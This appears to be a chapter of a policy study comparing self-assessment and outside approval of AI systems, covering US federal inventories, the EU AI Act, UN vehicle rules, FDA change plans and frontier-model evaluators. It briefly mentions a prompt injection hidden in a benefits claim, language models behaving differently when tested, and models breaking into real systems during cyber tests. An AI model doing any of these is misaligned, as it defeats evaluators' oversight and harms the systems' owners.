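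After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described what 28 agencies had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was incomplete. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

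So a self-assessment with a deadline can stop projects, but it's harder to tell why these ones stopped. An agency might withdraw a tool because testing revealed a danger, or because nobody had time to do the paperwork for something few people used.

Other agencies met the deadline by deciding that their systems were not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision. But the overall pattern deserves suspicion. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their high-risk status while eight had gained it. However, the definition had narrowed between the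 two inventories, which would produce such a pattern even if every official was honest.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agencies had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is hard to determine whether a system is the "principal basis" for a decision when it informs a person. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover the triage tool, but also many harmless tools.

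Waivers have had little effect so far. One of the few that FedScoop found waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the Department of Energy did not class the tool as high-impact. An agency that can remove a use from the high-impact category has little reason to ask for a waiver, which it would have to justify every year.

The boundary of the high-impact category has continued to move. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening. In August 2026, however, the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI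 game* (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general called in September for better classification of such uses.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with those principles. The policies must give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The benefits agency could use the same reporting channel for missed claims, though the contract terms would not require it to count them.

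### Test methods in Singapore, encouragement in Malaysia

Singapore's government has put more effort into helping organisations run tests. AI Verify, its testing framework and software, combines technical tests with questions about how an organisation manages its AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* defines robustness as a system's ability to function despite unexpected inputs, which a tester can measure by altering the inputs. It defines safety as the organisation having carried out a risk assessment and identified and mitigated the known risks. Because this definition concerns the organisation's process, an organisation could meet it with a tool that misses many urgent claims.

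In 2025 Singapore ran an assurance pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testers. The officer filling in the Australian form may not know how to test a language model, and this pairing addresses that weakness. The tester brings the methods, and the deployer knows what a harmful mistake would look like. Because the deployer still decides what to do with the results, the pairing does more to make up for the deployer's lack of testing knowledge than to correct its bias.

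After the pilot, the government consulted on a "Starter Kit" of voluntary guidelines for testing AI applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The foundation planned to build the kit and the pilot's findings into its free testing software.

All four risks apply to the triage tool. The model could invent a detail that isn't in a claim, produce an offensive summary or reveal one claimant's circumstances to another. A claimant could also add a hidden instruction to mark the claim as urgent. But the agency's main worry is that an urgent claim will end up in the routine pile, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the four. With a shared kit, an agency doesn't have to invent every test, but someone still has to work out which failures would hurt people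 in that particular use.

Malaysia's guidelines encourage developers and users to test their systems, and Appendix 9 contains an example of a performance index. A company can start from this example, but it still chooses what to measure and what score to accept. Averaging the scores can also hide a serious weakness. If the triage tool scored 98 for availability, 95 for staff satisfaction and 60 for finding urgent claims, its average would be about 84, although it would miss two in every five urgent claims.

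The MY-AI Standards platform followed in March 2026. Better access to standards would help, since Malaysia's principle doesn't name any that a system could be certified against. However, a Malaysian company can deploy a system without filling in anything like the Australian form, and the guidelines do not require it to tell anyone. The proposed law may change that for high-risk systems.

### Who gains from a low rating

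The best argument for self-assessment is that the people who run a project know things that an outsider would take weeks to discover. The benefits agency's staff know which phrases desperate people use, which offices are short of staff and how the supplier behaved last time. They can also raise a problem during design, when it is still easy to fix, whereas an outside inspector may not arrive until a week before launch.

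The people who assess a system usually want the project to go ahead. In Australia, a low rating lets a team skip eight sections of questions, and in the United States, a finding that a use is not high-impact removes all seven required practices. This can affect the results even if nobody lies, because an officer who is unsure whether six weeks without money is "moderate" or "major" harm knows that "moderate" means less work.

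Agencies can reduce this bias without bringing in outsiders. An officer from another team could rate the risks before seeing the project team's ratings. If the officer's ratings were regularly higher, the gap would measure the agency's optimism. The form could also require a date and a file for every answer, so that an approving officer could quickly see which answers contained only plans. The most useful step would be to write down in advance which result would stop the launch, such as missing more than one urgent claim in 50.

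Another option is to use a trigger that the team cannot easily influence. According to the WA Government, Western Australia sends a project to an advisory board if its remaining risk is mid-range or higher, if it costs more than $5 million, or if it uses money from a particular state fund. A project can therefore still reach the board when its team underrates the risk. However, cost is a poor measure of danger. The triage tool might cost only a few hundred thousand dollars and use no money from the fund, in which case it would reach the board only if the team rated its remaining risk as mid-range or higher.

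## Outside assessment and approval

The benefits agency could start using its triage tool without anyone outside the agency seeing any test results. The European Union's AI Act will require the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to complete a conformity assessment, a formal procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, before selling the system or putting it into service. Most providers may carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside inspection.

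### What a provider has to show

A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of eight areas that the Act lists, such as employment, education or essential public services. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs outside assessment under EU law. The rules cover anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Malaysian company that sold its system in Germany, for example, would have to comply.

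Article 9 of the Act requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before launch, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance, and these thresholds serve as acceptance criteria.

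Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with the training data. The article suggests measures such as backup and fail-safe plans.

Neither article sets a numerical threshold. The provider of a tool that finds urgent claims could decide that missing one in five of them is appropriate, write down its reasons and pass its own test. It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone else can challenge that decision before launch.

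### Who may assess their own system

Article 43 sets out two routes. Under "internal control", the provider checks that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the requirements, and that it built the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Under the other route, an independent organisation authorised by a government, called a "notified body", examines the quality system and the documentation and decides whether to issue a certificate.

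| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and elections | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance or inferring emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, which is often a notified body |

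In seven of the eight listed areas, the provider of any high-risk system may declare it compliant without an outside check. In biometrics, the remaining area, the provider may do the same if it follows the right standards, according to the original text in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that biometrics is the only listed area in which notified bodies currently have a role.

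A provider can also argue that its system isn't high-risk, even though its use is on the list. It has to document why the system poses no significant risk of harm and register it in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The triage tool's provider might try this, since the tool sorts claims but doesn't decide who is eligible. American agencies can make much the same argument, which is no stronger in Europe than in the United States.

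The July amendments also made clear that using an AI safety component doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the law covering the product lets manufacturers assess it themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they keep that option. But they must also have applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements.

The factory shuttle would probably count as machinery, which the amendments moved out of the main part of the Act. The Commission will instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. From January 2027, that regulation will require a notified body to assess machine-learned safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". The shuttle's pedestrian detector stops learning before anyone uses it, so the maker could argue that this phrase does not cover it.

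After a self-declared system launches, national authorities can still demand its documentation, order it off the market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover. But somebody has to notice a problem first, and a claimant whose urgent claim spent six weeks in the routine pile would know only that the payment was late.

### Late dates and missing standards

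No provider has to complete any of this yet. The rules for the eight listed areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union attributed the delays to late standards and late national authorities. The updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows the Act taking full effect only in 2028.

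Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems includes 31 in transport, among them high-level autonomous driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Listed systems must undergo a conformity assessment before they go into service, and most must comply by 1 March 2027.

The European delay lasts longer for systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment, so long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and to put off a redesign that would make the product safer.

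A provider that applies a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. So far only EN 18286, on quality management, is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Commission gave it legal effect by listing it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

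EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it and still sell an inaccurate system. The standards that bear more directly on Articles 9 and 15 are still drafts. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. So did the cybersecurity standard, which iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists for publication in January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 standards under development in the responsible committee, including a framework for trustworthiness. Until the missing standards appear, a face-recognition company could not use the self-assessment route unless the Commission wrote its own specifications.

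To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that get a positive response at the comment stage. They will leave any remaining comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A flaw that an expert reports now could therefore remain in a first edition, and companies that follow that edition would be presumed to comply with the law.

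### Approval for automated vehicles

Under a UN agreement of 1958, national authorities in Europe and Japan approve the safety of each type of vehicle, including driverless cars, and the other member countries accept their approval. Countries such as the United States and Canada belong to a separate agreement of 1998 and let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted common rules for automated driving in two versions, one for each agreement. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a Canadian law firm's briefing, calls them UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The car must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words of the draft that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*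 quotes. The manufacturer has to support this in several ways:

- It runs a safety management system, which covers the car from development to the end of its use and which auditors examine.
- It writes a safety case arguing that the car can handle the whole driving task.
- It tests the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It monitors the cars after sale and reports safety problems.

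GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes the last three in similar terms. UN News (2026) reported that simulators must also meet credibility criteria. If a simulator shows the shuttle stopping in eight metres on a wet surface but the real one takes ten, a thousand simulated passes are weak evidence that the real shuttle would pass.

The rules do not set a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts their "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. Setting no limit is defensible, because nobody can drive 275 million miles without a death before a launch. But it leaves much to each authority's judgement. A manufacturer may apply to any authority, and a lenient one's approval would still count in other countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a guidance document before the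 UN forum in November 2026 covered what evidence to ask for and how to apply the rules consistently.

Neither version binds anyone yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to member countries on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. Malaysia has belonged to the 1958 agreement since 2006, so the regulation will apply there unless the government objects or opts out. The other version has no effect until a country writes it into its own law.

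The rules in force today are older and narrower. A UN regulation from 2021 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, and the EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In the United States, no federal authority approves driverless cars before sale, but states can require permits, so California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways.

### Approval for medical devices

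American law is stricter about medical devices than about cars. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must agree before a company sells most devices of moderate or high risk, including software that analyses scans. For the riskiest devices, the company has to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials. For most AI devices, companies use an easier route called 510(k), which requires them to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

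Equivalence to an earlier device is a weaker claim than safety. If each new tumour detector found one percentage point fewer tumours than its predecessor, no single drop would look alarming, but the tenth successor would be ten points worse than the first detector. FDA reviewers can ask for more data, but their legal task is still to compare the new device with an earlier one.

The law excludes software for a hospital's administrative work from FDA review, so the booking agent would not need approval, even if it cancelled many scans by mistake. It probably would need approval if it also told patients whether their chest pain was serious.

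Since December 2022 the law has also let the FDA approve changes to a device in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour detector on images from new scanners and release the result only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours in images not used to train it. If the detector passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again, but it would have to apply again to use the detector for a different disease.

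The plan has to control how often the company may test a retrained version. Suppose a version that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company gives 20 such versions a fresh test each, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one passes. The FDA would therefore need to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### Outside testing of the most capable models

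A developer of a general-purpose model doesn't need comparable permission. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but it doesn't approve models in advance. Outside testing before release depends mainly on what developers agree to.

Government institutes do some of the outside assessment. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of the models' capabilities, but not of what a customer could make them do with the safeguards on. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating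 for cyber risk. According to Simmons & Simmons, the EU plans a similar capacity for cybersecurity risks, which should start work in 2027.

Two developers have gone further and let outside evaluators into the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

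| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share, some before release | Its own findings | None |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto but can narrowly redact | None announced |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | What the agreed scope covers | Independent reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | None announced |

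The METR staff have less power than the examiners who work inside large banks, though Anthropic compared the two. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to stop what it is doing, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's influence comes from what it publishes, and could still be considerable if customers and governments read its reports before a model's release rather than months later. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and weaker rights to publish.

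Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that this happened because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. The test environment therefore needs assurance too, starting with evidence that nothing inside it can reach outside systems.

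The White House has set the nearest deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline comes from a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

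Illinois is the first US state to make audits compulsory. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Simmons & Simmons, the auditor assesses whether the developer meets the law's requirements for a published safety framework. But the developer writes that framework, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk, so an auditor could confirm that the developer had kept to a threshold that was far too high.

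### Who checks the checkers

A national authority has to designate each European notified body, usually after an accreditation body has examined its staff, methods and independence. The European Union now also divides AI systems into types, each with a code, so that a body has to be competent in the technology it assesses. Image and video systems have one code, text systems have another, and AI agents share one with other "emerging" technologies, a very broad category in which to prove competence. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI inside them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

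Accreditation shows that an assessor has suitable people and procedures, but not that it would catch a dangerous fault. To check testing laboratories, an organiser sends the same sample to many of them and compares their answers. An accreditation body could similarly send several notified bodies the same pedestrian detector with planted faults, such as a tendency to miss people in wheelchairs, and count how many each one found. No comparable scheme exists for the evaluators of the most capable models, and hardly anyone outside that small field could judge their work.

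Notified bodies also have a conflict of interest, because providers generally choose and pay them. In one case, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the body made eight visits over about nine years, all announced in advance, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. The court held that the law then in force did not generally require it to examine either. Companies also pay fees to the FDA, but they cannot choose a different regulator in its place.

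The July amendments contain a partial remedy for some systems built on general-purpose models. When such a system needs outside assessment and falls under the Commission's AI Office, the Commission appoints a notified body to act on its behalf. The provider no longer chooses the body but still pays it directly.

An assessor's access matters as much as its independence. Under the AI Act, a notified body can examine the training and test data where relevant, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can examine the trained model's inner workings only after all other reasonable means of checking the system have failed. That may be enough for a pedestrian detector, because testing it on good images shows most of what an assessor needs to know. But a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, so an assessor who can only send it questions and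 read its answers is in a weaker position than METR's staff at Anthropic.

### When the system or its surroundings change

An approval applies to the system the assessor examined. European certificates last up to four years for systems in the eight listed areas and up to five for products. A provider might retrain its model dozens of times in that period. Any "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes the provider described in advance, much like the FDA's change plans. The UN rules for vehicles are stricter and, as Bennett Jones notes, do not allow a car to depend on a system that modifies itself while the car is driving.

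It is hard to say in general which changes are substantial. Retraining the shuttle's detector leaves its design documents unchanged, but it could remove the protection that the emergency brake and the camera gave each other. Even moving a button on the operator's screen could add half a second to every response. A sensible rule would be based on effects, with the provider rerunning the tests behind the approval after every change and asking for a new assessment if any result has moved by more than an agreed amount.

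A customer can also change a system in ways its maker never intended. Suppose the benefits agency uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that decides who is eligible for a payment. Under the AI Act, the agency then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to do the assessment. The amendments oblige the original provider to help with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Many model developers will probably add such a statement to their terms.

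Changes in the surroundings are harder to catch because nobody has to submit them for approval. The shuttle would keep its certificate even if new shifts at the factory put far more people on its route. The AI Act and the UN rules both require monitoring after sale, which is supposed to reveal such changes. But monitoring protects people only if the authority can then quickly suspend part of an approval, for example during the hours when shifts change.

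### Should outside checks be compulsory?

Even honest developers are poor judges of their own evidence. An outside assessor has less reason to overlook a slip such as the looser limit in SMIRK's safety case. Compulsory checks also protect careful companies, which would otherwise compete with rivals that spend nothing on testing.

Assessment costs more per shuttle for companies that sell fewer of them, though. If an assessment costs €200,000, a company that sells 1,000 shuttles pays €200 for each, and one that sells ten pays €20,000. The July amendments let smaller companies document their systems on a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. That reduces paperwork, but the shuttle's detector still needs its trial of 60,000 encounters, whatever the size of the company.

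Delay can also do harm if it keeps a safer version off the road. Suppose an outside review takes six months, during which a fleet of 100 shuttles runs for about 219,000 hours. The current software causes one dangerous missed stop per million hours, and a good update would halve that rate. Waiting for the review then leads to about 0.11 extra missed stops. But if the update is ten times worse than the current software, releasing it at once leads to about two extra. If the review would catch bad updates and nobody else would notice them in that time, waiting prevents more missed stops on average than it causes whenever more than about one update in 19 is bad. Six months is too long for a language model with a new version every two months, so approving the test procedure in advance makes more sense than approving each version.

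Critics have a stronger case when they say that the methods are immature. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools for responsible AI often cover isolated parts of a system's life and rarely connect what happens in use with the records an auditor would need. Official approval based on a weak test could be worse than no approval, because operators and the public would be less careful. Still, this is a better argument for narrow approvals than for none. An authority can approve the shuttle for one route, in daylight and without fog, and widen the approval as evidence comes in. It can't do that for a model that answers any question. For such a model, publishing a list of what the evaluators did and did not test is more honest than giving it a pass.

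Regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, is already a visible danger in standards-setting. Whoever writes the standard on accuracy will largely decide what "appropriate" means in Article 15, and large companies can afford to send experts to meetings for years. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and gives it legal effect only if the review is positive. On 27 November 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Evaluators of the most capable models are also at risk of capture, since a developer can reward a friendly evaluator with better access. But self-assessment would not solve the problem, because it leaves the whole decision to the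 company.

Compulsory checks make most sense where people bear a risk they did not choose and would struggle to notice a failure or undo the harm. This applies to the pedestrians on the shuttle's route and to the benefits agency's claimants, although the European rules let the provider assess the benefits system itself. A regulator that cannot afford to examine every self-declared system could pick one in ten at random before launch. That would cost about a tenth as much, and every provider would still have to prepare its evidence for a possible outside review. The selection would have to be truly random, and the penalty for a false declaration would have to be large enough to deter providers with a 90% chance of escaping it.
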